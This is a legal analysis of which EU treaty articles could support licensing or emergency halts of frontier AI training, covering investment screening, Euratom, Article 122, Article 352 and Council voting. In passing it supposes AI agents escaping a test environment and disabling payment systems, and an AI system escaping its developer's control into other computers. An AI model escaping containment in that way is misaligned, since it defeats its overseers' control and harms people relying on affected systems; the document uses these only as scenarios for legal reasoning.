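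In January 2024 the European Commission proposed a new regulation that would cover purchases through EU subsidiaries. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)23* (2024), the Commission reasons that these purchases take place within the internal market, so the law needs Article 114 as well as Article 207. To support the use of Article 114, the Commission could cite 21 member states whose screening systems differed in scope, deadlines and criteria. This is far better evidence of diverging national laws than the EU has for licences on AI models.

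Legislators accepted this argument in the EU's *Regulation on the screening of foreign investments in the Union* of 17 June 2026, which cites both articles. Every member state must now set up a screening system, and from 17 January 2028 each must require prior authorisation for foreign investments in certain sensitive companies. Under an annex, these include companies that research or develop technology for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, as defined in the AI Act.

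If an American company wanted to take control of a French laboratory that trains such models, it would therefore need the French government's approval before completing the purchase. Other member states and the Commission could comment, but France would decide. The rule does not cover a foreign company that sets up a new laboratory, although a member state may choose to screen that too.

The regulation applies to a laboratory because of its research, even if the laboratory sells no models. It still offers little support for a training licence under Article 114, because it requires permission for an investment, which is plainly an economic transaction, and the new owner can train any model after the sale.

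### The environment and the precautionary principle

Under Articles 191 to 193, the EU can legislate to protect the environment and human health and to ensure that natural resources are used prudently. It can harmonise national laws, but Article 193 lets member states keep or adopt stricter measures. A developer could therefore face different rules in each country even after the EU had legislated.

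Data centres are the obvious target for energy and environmental rules, since they use large amounts of electricity and, often, water for cooling. The Energy Efficiency Directive already requires operators of data centres with an installed computing capacity of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use. It rests on Article 194, the treaty's energy article. Article 192, the environment article, could support further duties, such as limits on pollution or water use, although some measures on water supply and the choice of energy sources require unanimity.

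Environmental limits on data centres would be a poor substitute for a limit on training. A cap on a data centre's electricity use would affect a company that streams films as much as one that trains a frontier model, and a developer could spread its training over several sites to stay under the cap. If legislators applied the cap only to frontier developers, the Court might conclude that the real aim was to restrict what models can do, and that the environment article was the wrong legal basis.

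Two older laws could support a broader argument. The directive on industrial accidents involving dangerous chemicals, which is based on Article 192, requires operators to assess what could go wrong and national authorities to close a site if its safety measures are seriously deficient. Another environmental directive requires laboratories to get official consent before they begin the riskier kinds of work with genetically modified microorganisms, even if they never sell anything. A similar requirement for AI training would be hard to base on Article 114.

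The comparison fails because the harms differ. The directive can naturally be described as protecting the environment because a microbe can escape into the air or water, whereas an AI system that escapes its developer's control enters other computers. Such a system might eventually help someone release a pathogen, but so might a chemistry textbook, and on that reasoning Article 192 would cover almost every dangerous technology. The article could more plausibly support safety rules for AI systems that control chemical plants or design microorganisms in a laboratory.

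Article 191 also contains the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before scientists have proved it. In *Pfizer* (2002), a manufacturer challenged an EU ban on using one of its antibiotics in animal feed. The EU feared that bacteria would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to humans. The EU's lower court upheld the ban even though the science was uncertain, but said that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough and that authorities must first assess the evidence as thoroughly as they can.

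The courts apply the precautionary principle to health and safety in general, so legislators could invoke it for an AI law based on Article 114. They would then need less proof that a model is dangerous, which would help them show that a strict rule is proportionate despite disagreement about the danger. But the principle guides how the EU uses a power and does not create one, so legislators would still have to prove that national laws would obstruct the market.

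### Articles that fund or coordinate

**Industry.** Under Article 173 the EU can support what member states do to make industry more competitive, "excluding any harmonisation" of their laws. It can pay for computing centres or training courses, but it cannot use this article to require a developer to test its models.

**Research.** Articles 179 to 188 let the EU run research programmes and set up joint undertakings, bodies that pool money from the EU, member states and sometimes companies. One, the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, buys supercomputers and supports the EU's "AI factories". The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI Development act* (2025) describes these factories, and the larger "gigafactories" planned to follow them, as a way to provide computers for training AI models.

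Funding gives the EU some influence. The EU could make safety tests a condition of using a publicly funded supercomputer without harmonising any national law. But a developer that disliked the condition could train elsewhere, and the largest developers own or rent far more computing power than the EU can offer.

Article 168, on public health, allows binding common standards for only a few subjects, including medicines, medical devices, blood and organs. The EU's medical devices regulation, based on Articles 114 and 168, covers software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis or treatment. That could include a product built on a frontier model, but not the model in general. For other health threats, the EU may monitor, warn and coordinate but may not harmonise national laws. The EU's system for cross-border health emergencies would cover an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, but Article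 168 would not let the EU regulate the company whose model had helped the attacker.

### Combining articles: chips and cloud computing

A law can combine a treaty article that permits funding with one that allows binding rules, as the Chips Act of 2023 does with Articles 173(3) and 114. One part of the Act pays for research facilities and design tools to strengthen the European semiconductor industry, as Article 173 permits. Other parts concern security of supply. In a severe shortage, the Commission can demand information from chip companies and require certain factories to put urgent orders first.

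Article 173 could not have supported the Chips Act's binding rules on its own, so the legislators gave the law two separate aims, one for industry and one for the internal market. In *Tobacco Advertising I*, the Court said that legislators may not use other articles to get around an express ban on harmonisation, so each binding rule has to serve the internal market in its own right. There is no known challenge to the Chips Act on this ground.

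The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June 2026, also cites Articles 114 and 173(3) together. The proposal aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to make Europe less dependent on foreign providers, three of which control over 70% of its cloud market. To justify using Article 114, which covers the internal market, the Commission argues that member states have different rules on data centre permits and different criteria for buying cloud services. For Article 173(3), which covers industrial policy, it argues that a shortage of computing power is holding European companies back.

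The proposal would let the Commission recognise "frontier AI priority projects" and help them obtain computing power, while safety duties would stay in the AI Act. If legislators wanted to attach safety conditions to that help, Article 173 would probably be a sufficient legal basis, because a company could avoid the conditions by not applying.

The public purchasing rules in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act are harder to defend under Article 114. They would require public bodies whose work is important for public order to buy cloud services that meet set levels of independence from foreign control. Replacing several national standards with one EU standard would help trade between member states. But the rules are largely aimed at security, and they would exclude some providers from contracts they can win today. The proposal is still before the Parliament and the Council. Raconteur's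 *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for adoption.

### Euratom: a treaty for one technology

In 1957 the founders of the European Communities signed a separate treaty on nuclear energy instead of relying on general articles on trade or industry. The treaty created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), to which all EU member states belong. The treaty gives the institutions express powers over a single technology, including several that would be hard to derive from Article 114.

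- **Safety standards.** Euratom sets basic standards to protect workers and the public from radiation, and member states must apply them whether or not anyone sells the material.
- **Dangerous experiments.** Under Article 34 of the Euratom Treaty, a state that hosts a particularly dangerous experiment must take extra safety measures and first ask the Commission for its opinion. If the effects could reach other member states, the Commission must agree.
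- **Supply.** A Euratom agency has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for the supply of nuclear materials, and the Community formally owns the materials most useful for weapons.
- **Inspections.** Operators must keep records and declare what they use the material for. The Commission's inspectors must have access at all times to the places, data and people involved. If an operator refuses, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order.
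- **Sanctions.** The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw assistance, place a company under outside administration for up to four months, or take its nuclear material away. It put a fuel manufacturer in Lingen, Germany, under administration in 1990, and the Court upheld the decision.

The Court has also read these powers broadly. The treaty refers to protecting people from radiation, but in 2002 the Court held that Euratom could act on the safety of nuclear installations too, reasoning that the two cannot be separated. National authorities still license the power stations.

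An equivalent treaty chapter for AI would mainly solve the problem of regulating training. The EU could set safety standards for every large training run on its territory, including those of universities and of companies that keep their models to themselves, without having to predict conflicting national laws or show an effect on trade. A provision like Article 34 would come close to requiring a licence for the riskiest runs. Inspectors could enter a laboratory before a model existed as a product, and the power to take material away could become a power to cut off computing capacity, which would provide a firm legal basis for emergency orders. Proportionality and fundamental rights would still limit these powers.

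Some of Euratom's methods would work poorly for AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare it with the records, but a developer can secretly copy a model's weights and keep the original. Advanced chips are easier to count, so an AI chapter would probably have to track them instead. The Court held in 2005 that Euratom does not cover military uses of nuclear energy, and an AI chapter might have the same gap. Adding the chapter would also require a treaty amendment ratified by every member state.

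## Can the EU act in an emergency, or where no article fits?

The ordinary legislative procedure is far too slow to stop a dangerous training run. Article 122 TFEU gives the EU a faster procedure in an economic emergency. Article 352 lets the EU act where the treaties set an objective but provide no power to achieve it.

### What Article 122 allows

Article 122 is in the treaty's chapter on economic policy and contains two legal bases. The first paragraph allows the Council to adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation" in a spirit of solidarity between member states, in particular if severe difficulties arise in the supply of certain products, notably energy. The second lets the Council grant EU financial assistance to a member state in severe difficulties because of a natural disaster or an exceptional occurrence beyond its control.

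Under both paragraphs, the Commission proposes a measure and the Council decides on it by qualified majority. The Parliament cannot amend or reject the measure. The second paragraph requires the Council's president to inform the Parliament about financial assistance, but the first doesn't mention the Parliament. If a measure affects the EU budget, the Parliament and the Council discuss the cost under a joint declaration, as the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)* explains, but the Council still decides.

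The words "in particular" show that a supply shortage is one example of a qualifying difficulty, so other economic difficulties may qualify too. The Court of Justice has said little about which ones do. In *Pringle* (2012), it held that the first paragraph cannot support financial assistance to member states with severe financing problems.

### From saving gas to freezing Russian assets

The EU seldom used Article 122 before the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Council relied on it for loans to protect jobs and for a €750 billion recovery fund. The Council used it again for a series of measures after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

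| Measure | What it does | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Gas saving (August 2022) | Asked member states to cut gas use by 15% over the winter and let the Council make the cut compulsory | One year, extended to March 2024 |
| Solidarity contribution (October 2022) | Imposed a levy on unusually high profits of oil, gas, coal and refinery companies | Profits of 2022 and 2023 |
| Gas price cap (December 2022) | Limited prices on gas exchanges if they rose far above world prices | One year, extended to January 2025 |
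| SAFE (May 2025) | Lends governments up to €150 billion for defence purchases | Loans available until the end of 2030 |
| Russian assets (December 2025) | Prohibits transfers of immobilised assets back to Russia's central bank | No fixed end date |

The procedure is fast. The Council adopted the gas-saving regulation 16 days after the Commission proposed it, although Hungary and Poland voted against.

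The December 2025 measure shows that the choice of article can remove a national veto. EU sanctions had immobilised about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. The member states had to renew those sanctions unanimously every six months, so a single government could have released the money by refusing to renew them. The Council instead used Article 122, which requires only a qualified majority, to prohibit returning the assets, and Hungary and Slovakia were outvoted. It reasoned that returning them would help Russia continue the war, which would cause further serious damage to Europe's economy. No product was in short supply, and most of the damage lay in the future. No court is known to have ruled on whether Article 122 covers such a case.

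The Court of Justice of the EU is closer to ruling on the 2022 solidarity contribution. Energy companies challenged national versions of the levy in Belgium, Ireland and Italy, and courts there referred questions to the Court, which scheduled a hearing for 9 June 2026, according to its *Hearings*. On 22 October, Advocate General Rantos advised the judges, who have yet to rule, that Article 122(1) was a valid basis. The Court's *Advocate General Rantos* (2026) reports that he considered the levy an "urgent, temporary and proportionate economic measure" that softened the crisis for businesses and consumers through a joint effort by the member states. He also found no breach of the right to property or the freedom to conduct a business, because the levy was temporary and took only exceptional revenue.

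His opinion matters for AI because the solidarity contribution imposed a burden on private companies, as an order to stop training would. Most large uses of Article 122 have instead given money to governments.

### The Parliament's case against the defence loans

The Parliament has objected most strongly to SAFE (Security Action for Europe), a regulation under which the Commission borrows on the capital markets and lends the money to governments for weapons and other defence equipment. The regulation also simplifies joint purchasing and exempts the purchases from value added tax. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided unanimously that Article 122 was the wrong legal basis (Agence Europe, *European Parliament’s Committee on Legal Affairs considers use of Article 122 inappropriate*). On 20 August 2025 the Parliament asked the Court to annul the regulation (case C-560/25).

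*Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (Council of the EU, 2025), a note by the Council's lawyers, sets out the Parliament's two pleas. The first is that SAFE pursues industrial policy in the defence sector, so it should have been based on Article 173, which requires the ordinary legislative procedure. The second is that the Council did not adequately explain its choice of article, as Article 296 requires. The Council had until 7 November 2025 to lodge its defence, which is not public. The regulation describes the loans as an exceptional and temporary response to an urgent threat. *Kubilius* (Bonini, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, called Article 122 the "sole and appropriate legal basis".

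*Moving towards a SAFE Defense Policy in Europe* (2025), an analysis on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, supports the Parliament. It argues that the second paragraph of Article 122 covers sudden shocks, whereas Europe's dependence on American military spending had been visible since the Obama administration. It also doubts the urgency, because the Parliament had quickly passed earlier laws on ammunition and joint procurement. It sees little solidarity in the scheme, because any state may apply for loans whatever its economic need, and the three largest borrowers may together take up to 60% of the money.

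A danger can build up for years and still become acute within weeks, as Europe's dependence on Russian gas did, so the point about suddenness is less decisive than it looks. The Parliament's better argument is that SAFE aims to expand an industry's capacity over several years, which is what Article 173 is for.

The case was still pending at its latest known step, on 21 May 2026. No Advocate General's opinion or judgment is known to have followed. Even if the Parliament wins, the loans will probably continue for a time, because it has asked the Court to keep the regulation's effects in place. Bonini reports that the Commission would then have to propose a replacement under the ordinary legislative procedure.

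### Could the Council halt training after an accident?

Suppose AI agents escape from a test environment and disable payment systems in several member states. The Commission then proposes a regulation that halts every training run above 10^25 operations in the EU for three months while investigators look for the cause.

The economic condition would be fairly easy to meet. If shops could not take payments and companies could not pay wages, the economic situation would call for a response, and the Council could argue that more training might cause another failure. The halt would also have to help with the economic situation. If the agents came from a model already in use, stopping the training of other models would do little, and the Commission can already have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market. A developer could also argue that Article 122 applies "without prejudice to any other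 procedures", so the Council should not use it to avoid the ordinary procedure when there is time to legislate.

The Council would need to explain how its measure reflects solidarity. It could say that a training run in one member state endangers all of them, and that the states with the largest data centres should not have to decide alone whether to bear the cost of stopping training. It could strengthen the argument by compensating the companies or states that lose most.

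A safety risk alone would probably not qualify under Article 122. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can design a dangerous pathogen, but nobody has used it. The Council could cite the Russian assets regulation, which was also aimed at predicted harm, and argue that a pandemic would severely damage the economy. But almost every grave danger would have economic effects. If such effects were enough, Article 122 would become a general emergency power, and the Court rejected the same kind of reasoning about the internal market in *Tobacco Advertising I*. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face would not qualify either, because a breach at one company does not amount to a severe difficulty for the EU's economy.

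The treaty sets no maximum duration. The gas measures initially applied for a year and the Council extended them while the crisis lasted, so a halt of a few months with a fixed end date and regular reviews would fit past practice. Rantos's reasoning depends heavily on the levy being temporary. If the Council kept renewing a halt long after payments had recovered, or turned it into a permanent ceiling on compute, it would be making AI policy without the Parliament, which is the complaint in the SAFE case.

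One advantage of Article 122 over Article 114 is that the Council would not have to show that national laws differ or that anyone will sell the model. A halt could therefore cover a company's internal research models, though only in the EU.

### Crisis powers adopted in advance

Legislators can also write emergency powers into an ordinary law in advance. The Parliament then helps decide what the authorities may do, and the authorities can act within days when a crisis comes.

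The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024, which rests mainly on Article 114, is the broadest example. It was a response to the pandemic, when member states closed borders and blocked mask exports to each other. The Act has applied since 29 May 2026. In a serious crisis, the Council can activate an "emergency mode" for up to six months and extend it if necessary. Member states then face tighter limits on restricting free movement, and the Commission can seek information from companies and ask them to prioritise orders for crucial goods. These powers keep goods, services and workers moving, but they don't let the Commission order a company to stop an activity because it is dangerous. The Act would therefore help with shortages after an AI accident but could not be used to halt training.

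The Digital Services Act of 2022, also based on Article 114, comes closer. If extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health, the Commission can require very large online platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to take measures against it. The national regulators must first recommend this. The requirement lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it once by up to three more. Each company chooses its own measures. The Commission can use this power without any economic difficulty, because it is part of a law that already regulates these companies in the market.

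Legislators could add a similar clause to the AI Act, with a stronger power to suspend training for a fixed period after a serious incident. The clause would not require proof of economic damage, which is the weakest point in relying on Article 122. But it would need Article 114 as its legal basis, so it would be most secure for models that a developer intends to sell.

The Council could instead adopt a standing framework under Article 122, as it did in October 2022 for medical supplies in public health emergencies. That would leave the Parliament out. The framework would also be hard to call an urgent response if no AI incident had yet harmed the economy.

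### Filling a gap with Article 352

Article 352 gives the EU a reserve power to act where no other treaty article provides the necessary power. The action must be necessary to attain one of the treaties' objectives and must fall within the policies the treaties define. The Commission proposes the measure, the Council must agree unanimously, and the Parliament must consent but cannot amend the text. The Commission must also alert national parliaments to the proposal so that they can check whether it respects subsidiarity.

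The Council has used the article before for a subject that the treaties did not mention. In 1979 it based a directive protecting wild birds on Article 352's predecessor alone, although the treaties had no articles on environmental protection until 1987. The directive restricted hunting and trapping, whether or not anyone sold the birds.

The article itself rules out measures that harmonise national laws where the treaties exclude harmonisation, and measures that pursue objectives of the common foreign and security policy. A declaration attached to the treaties adds that a measure may not rely solely on the broad aims in Article 3(1) TEU, such as peace.

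The Court of Justice further limited the reserve power in Opinion 2/94 (1996). The Council had asked whether the European Community, the EU's forerunner, could join the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court in Strasbourg. No article gave the Community that power, so several governments proposed using the reserve power. The Court rejected this, holding that the reserve power cannot widen the Community's powers beyond the general framework of the treaty, or in effect amend the treaty without following the amendment procedure. Joining would have placed the Community under another international court and changed how it protected human rights, which the Court considered to be of "constitutional significance". The member states later amended the treaties, and Article 6 TEU now requires the EU to join.

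A licence for training models that nobody sells might pass these tests. The EU already has policies on research and the internal market, and licensing one risky activity is a modest addition compared with submitting to a foreign court. Lawyers would have to show that the licence was more than industrial, health or research policy, where the EU has little or no power to displace national rules. An EU authority that could inspect every laboratory and seize computing capacity would be much closer to the constitutional change that Opinion 2/94 ruled out.

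### Why governments rarely use it

Unanimity is harder to reach because of a 2009 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on the Lisbon Treaty, which gave the EU treaties their present form. The judges allowed Germany to ratify the treaty but objected that Article 352 could extend EU action to almost any field without a treaty amendment. They required the German parliament to approve each use beforehand. The law that followed requires Germany's representative in the Council to vote against a proposal under Article 352 unless a German statute approving it is in force. The representative cannot abstain, because an abstention does not prevent unanimity. Passing a statute through both chambers usually takes months, so Article 352 is of little use in an emergency.

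In 2012 the Commission proposed a regulation on the right to strike under Article 352. It was responding to trade unions' anger at *Viking* and *Laval* (2007), in which the Court of Justice ruled that strikes could unlawfully restrict companies' freedom to do business across borders. The proposal stated that neither the right to strike nor these economic freedoms took precedence over the other. It became known as Monti II, after the former commissioner Mario Monti, who had recommended action on the question. Article 153 TFEU, on social policy, could not be the legal basis because it excludes the right to strike. The Commission argued that this exclusion applied only to measures based on Article 153.

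Twelve national parliaments or chambers objected to the proposal. Together they had 19 votes, one more than a yellow card required. Many doubted that the EU had the power to act at all. Trade unions also opposed the proposal because they thought it did too little to reverse the Court's rulings. The Commission withdrew it in September 2012, saying that it was unlikely to win enough support in the Parliament and the Council. A training licence could fail in the same way, since a single government that wanted to attract AI laboratories could block it.

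### Writing AI into the treaties

If no existing article is enough, the member states can amend the treaties under Article 48 TEU. Any government, the Parliament or the Commission may propose an amendment. The European Council decides by simple majority whether to examine it, and normally calls a convention of national and European politicians to prepare a text. For a smaller change it can skip the convention if the Parliament consents. A conference of governments must then agree unanimously, and every member state must ratify the result under its own constitution. In Ireland this may require a referendum, and voters there rejected the Lisbon Treaty in June 2008 before approving it in October 2009.

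Article 48 also contains a simplified procedure for amending the rules on the EU's internal policies, without a convention or a conference. It requires every government's agreement and approval in every member state, and it cannot be used to increase the EU's competences. In *Pringle*, the Court allowed it to be used for an amendment on the eurozone's rescue fund because the amendment gave the EU no new power. An article allowing the EU to license AI training where Article 114 does not would give the EU a new power, so it would require the full procedure.

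Governments have shown little sign of wanting to start revising the EU treaties. In November 2023 the European Parliament proposed a wide set of changes, and the European Council is not known to have voted on whether to examine them.

A treaty article that only named artificial intelligence might achieve nothing. The Lisbon Treaty added an article on space policy, Article 189 TFEU, but it excluded harmonisation of national laws. When the Commission proposed common safety rules for satellites in June 2025, it had to base them on Article 114. To support a training licence, an AI article would have to expressly allow harmonisation and cover models that nobody places on the market. The governments would also have to choose the voting rule, and the states most reluctant to give up control over AI could refuse to sign unless the article required unanimity.

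## How does the choice of article change who can block a law?

Under Article 114 TFEU, the EU could require frontier AI developers to obtain a licence even if twelve governments opposed it. Under Article 352, one government could stop the same law. The table compares the articles that might support rules on these companies, including three that usually give each government a veto:

- Article 113 covers indirect taxes, which could include a tax on the computing power used for training.
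- Article 115 covers directives on the internal market, including subjects that Article 114 excludes, such as employees' rights.
- Article 31 TEU sets the voting rules for foreign policy, including decisions to impose sanctions on a foreign developer.

| Article | Council vote | Parliament's role | Opt-outs | Veto or brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 TFEU (personal data) | Qualified majority | Must agree | Denmark and, in part, Ireland, for data use in policing and criminal justice | None |
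| 83 TFEU (crime) | Qualified majority | Must agree | Denmark stays out; Ireland chooses | Emergency brake; any state can veto an addition to the list of crimes |
| 113 TFEU (indirect taxes) | Unanimity | Gives an opinion | None | Any state |
| 114 TFEU (internal market) | Qualified majority | Must agree | None | None |
| 115 TFEU (other market directives) | Unanimity | Gives an opinion | None | Any state |
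| 122 TFEU (economic emergencies) | Qualified majority | None, though the Council reports financial aid to it | None | None |
| 192(1) TFEU (environment) | Qualified majority | Must agree | None | None |
| 192(2) TFEU (environmental taxes, some water and energy measures) | Unanimity | Gives an opinion | None | Any state |
| 207 TFEU (trade laws) | Qualified majority | Must agree | None | None, though some trade agreements need unanimity |
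| 352 TFEU (reserve power) | Unanimity | Can reject but not amend | None | Any state |
| 31 TEU (foreign policy) | Usually unanimity | Gives views on the main choices | None | Any state |

Moving a proposal from Article 114 to Article 115 would give every government a veto and take away the Parliament's power to reject the law.

In foreign policy, a government that opposes a decision can abstain and declare that it will not apply it, which leaves the others free to adopt it. Kiorri (2026), in *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks*, counts two uses of this option, by Cyprus in 2008 over an EU mission to Kosovo and by Ireland, Austria and Malta in 2022 over lethal aid to Ukraine.

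### Which governments could block a licence?

Each January, the Council updates the population figures used for the 65% threshold for a qualified majority. For 2026, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts the total at 452.2 million, so the governments in favour must represent at least 293.9 million people. Four or more states can block a law if they represent more than 35% of the population, or just over 158.2 million people. Thirteen states can block a law whatever their size, because only 14 would be left to vote in favour, one short of the required 15.

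Applied to a licence law under Article 114, these figures give the following results:

| States against the licence | Share of population | Can they block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 46.8% | No, because they are only three |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 47.0% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Ireland, Luxembourg | Just over 35% | Yes, with about 1,600 people to spare |
| Germany, France, Ireland, Malta | Just under 35% | No |
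| Spain, Poland, Romania, Netherlands, Belgium, Czechia, Portugal | 34.8% | No |
| The same seven and Sweden | 37.1% | Yes |
| The 13 smallest states | 9.6% | Yes, by number |

The first row follows from a special rule in Article 16 TEU, which treats the population condition as met if only three states oppose a law. The three largest states therefore cannot block a licence by themselves, and the other 24 could adopt it although they represent only 53.2% of the population. The three could block it if any fourth state joined them, even Malta, which has 574,250 people.

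Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, since only votes in favour count towards the 15 states and the 65%. Several governments that opposed a licence could therefore block it without condemning it in public, by abstaining and saying that they needed more time.

Under Article 352, Malta, with 0.13% of the EU's population, could block the licence alone. It couldn't do so under Article 114, because the member states gave up their vetoes over most market rules in the Single European Act, which took effect in 1987 and created that article's predecessor. Article 352 goes beyond the powers they have granted, so they must all agree each time the EU uses it.

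### Changing a proposal against the Commission's will

A majority of governments in the Council can reject a Commission proposal, but Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires unanimity to amend one without the Commission's agreement, except in some budget matters and the last stage of the ordinary legislative procedure. If the Commission proposed a licence for models trained with more than 10^25 operations and 20 governments wanted the threshold at 10^26, they would have to persuade either the Commission or the other seven governments.

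Under the same rule, if the Commission proposed only reporting duties, a majority in the Council could not replace them with a licensing requirement unless the Commission agreed.

The exception in the ordinary procedure is conciliation, in which the Parliament and the Council negotiate after each has considered the law twice without agreeing. The Council can then accept a joint text by qualified majority even if the Commission objects. Negotiations seldom reach this stage. The Commission takes part in the trilogues and normally changes its proposal to match the deal, as Article 293 allows until the Council acts.

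The Commission can also withdraw a proposal. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that it may do so when the Parliament and the Council plan an amendment that would defeat the proposal's purpose, but that it must give reasons and cannot use withdrawal as a general veto.

The legal basis is part of the Commission's proposal, so if the Commission based a licence on Article 114, all 27 governments would have to agree to move it to Article 352. All the governments did agree to such a change in 1989, when they moved the titanium dioxide directive to the environment article. A government that wants a veto therefore usually has to lose the vote in the Council and then sue.

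The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not include the duties on model developers. If the Commission had opposed adding them, France alone could have kept them out of the Council's text, at least until conciliation.

### The three-country paper of November 2023

In November 2023, three weeks before the final deal on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models, the term then in use for general-purpose AI models. Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report, quotes their central demand as "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The three governments argued that the danger lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. According to TechInformed, their proposal would have required developers to draw up model cards, short documents describing a model. Euractiv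 (2023) reports that the governments wanted no penalties at first. European developers, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for light rules.

The three states had 47.1% of the EU's population under the figures that applied when the Council adopted the Act in May 2024. They needed one more government to block the whole law. But blocking it would also have stopped the rules on AI systems, which they supported, and the European elections of June 2024 left little time to start again. Nor could the three governments set the Act's terms alone, because the Parliament also had to agree and it wanted binding duties.

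About ten days later, the Spanish presidency put forward a merged text that gave them part of what they wanted. The Council of the European Union described it as containing "only very limited obligations" and introducing codes of practice. Developers could show that they complied with the law by following a code approved by the Commission, and those that did not would have to prove compliance by other adequate means.

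The final Act kept several things that the three governments had asked for, though usually in a stricter form:

- **Codes.** Recital 117 in the European Union's *AI Act* calls codes of practice "a central tool" for complying with the duties on models. They help a developer to meet its legal duties but do not replace them.
- **Documentation.** The Act's documentation duties cover much of what a model card would.
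- **Evaluation.** The Spanish text would have made every provider of a general-purpose model evaluate it. The Act requires this only for models with systemic risk.
- **Penalties.** The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only a year later. This resembles the request for no penalties at first, although the paper may not have been the reason for the delay.

The three governments did not win their main point. The duties are binding, and the Commission can fine developers that breach them. The ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text in February 2024.

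The episode suggests that a licence would be hard to pass, because governments representing nearly half the EU's population resisted even testing and documentation duties. They may think differently after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but the Commission has not proposed a licence, so we don't know how they would vote.

### Opt-outs and the emergency brake

Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU law on justice and home affairs, which includes police cooperation and criminal law. Denmark does not take part in new laws in this field, and in 2015 its voters rejected a plan to let it choose case by case. Ireland can choose case by case. It can join the negotiations by giving notice within three months of a proposal, or accept the law after the others have adopted it.

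The AI Act's limits on certain police uses of AI are based on Article 16 TFEU, and the treaties extend the Danish and Irish opt-outs to data protection rules for police and criminal courts. Denmark is therefore not bound by those limits (Recital 41). Ireland is exempt only where it has also stayed out of the EU rules on the police or judicial cooperation in question (Recital 40). Both countries must apply the rest of the Act, because Article 114 has no opt-outs.

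The choice of article decides whether an opt-out applies, but a government cannot argue that an article is the right one because it would let the government use its opt-out. For example, in 2014 the Court annulled a directive on tracing foreign drivers because it was based on the police article. That directive did not bind Denmark, Ireland or the United Kingdom. Its 2015 replacement, based on the transport article, bound all three but gave them extra time to put it into national law.

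A directive based on Article 83 that made it a crime to hide dangerous test results would exclude Denmark from the start. The Council would count only the participating states, so the directive would need the support of at least 55% of them, representing at least 65% of their combined population.

Those states also have an emergency brake. A government that considers that a draft would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system can suspend the procedure by referring the draft to the European Council. The heads of state or government then have four months to reach a consensus and send the draft back to the Council. If they fail, at least nine states can go ahead with the draft among themselves without the Council's permission.

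The brake is weaker than a veto because it cannot stop those nine states from going ahead. It could still matter for AI developers. German law, for instance, punishes companies with administrative fines rather than criminal convictions. If a directive required criminal convictions for companies as well as their managers, the German government would have a plausible reason to use the brake. No government is known to have used it against a directive under Article 83, perhaps because negotiators usually soften contentious provisions first.

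### Choosing an article to avoid a veto

The best-known dispute about avoiding a veto concerned working hours. A 1993 directive limited the average working week to 48 hours and guaranteed daily rest and four weeks of paid leave. The Commission had proposed it under Article 118a of the treaty then in force. That article covered workers' health and safety and required only a qualified majority. The British government, which opposed EU regulation of working hours, abstained and then asked the Court to annul the directive.

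The United Kingdom argued that the directive was really about employment and social policy, and so should have rested on the predecessor of Article 115 or of Article 352, both of which required unanimity. The treaty excluded employees' rights from the general market article, so the United Kingdom accused the other governments of using health and safety to get round its veto. Because Article 118a was in the main treaty, the directive also bound the United Kingdom despite its opt-out from a separate agreement on social policy.

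The Court ruled against the United Kingdom on 12 November 1996 in *United Kingdom v Council* (C-84/94). The Court read "health" and "safety" broadly, citing the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. It found that the directive's main aim was to protect workers and that its effects on employment did not change this. It also rejected the claim that the Council had misused its powers, because the United Kingdom had not shown that the directive mainly pursued some other purpose.

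The Court annulled one sentence, which said that the weekly rest period should in principle include Sunday, because the Council had not explained why rest on a Sunday was better for workers' health than rest on another day.

Under the ruling, if a measure fits two descriptions, the Commission may choose the one that leads to majority voting, and the Court will check only whether the measure's aim and content support that choice. The Council took the same approach in December 2025 when it used Article 122 to keep Russian assets frozen, though no court has yet approved that use.

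This approach would help a licence to sell models more than a licence to train models that nobody sells. The working time directive did govern conditions at work, the subject of Article 118a, whereas calling a training rule a market rule does not create a market in the models. The sentence about Sundays also shows that a valid law can lose a provision that its drafters never tied to its legal basis.

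### Switching to majority voting

There are two ways to get round a veto without amending the treaties. One is the switching clause in Article 48(7) TEU, often called a *passerelle*, which lets the European Council replace unanimity with qualified majority voting in a particular area, or move a subject into the ordinary legislative procedure. Every head of state or government must agree, the Parliament must consent by a majority of all its members, and any national parliament can stop the change by objecting within six months. The clause does not cover defence or decisions with military implications.

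The obvious weakness of the switching clauses is that "you can only end unanimity with unanimity", as Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre told Kiorri. Nobody has used any of them since the Lisbon Treaty introduced the general one in 2009. In 2025 Marie Bjerre, the Danish minister then speaking for the Council's presidency, said they could cover 67 cases but acknowledged that governments did not agree on using them, according to Agence Europe's *Lack of unanimity in EU Council prevents any revision of European Treaties*.

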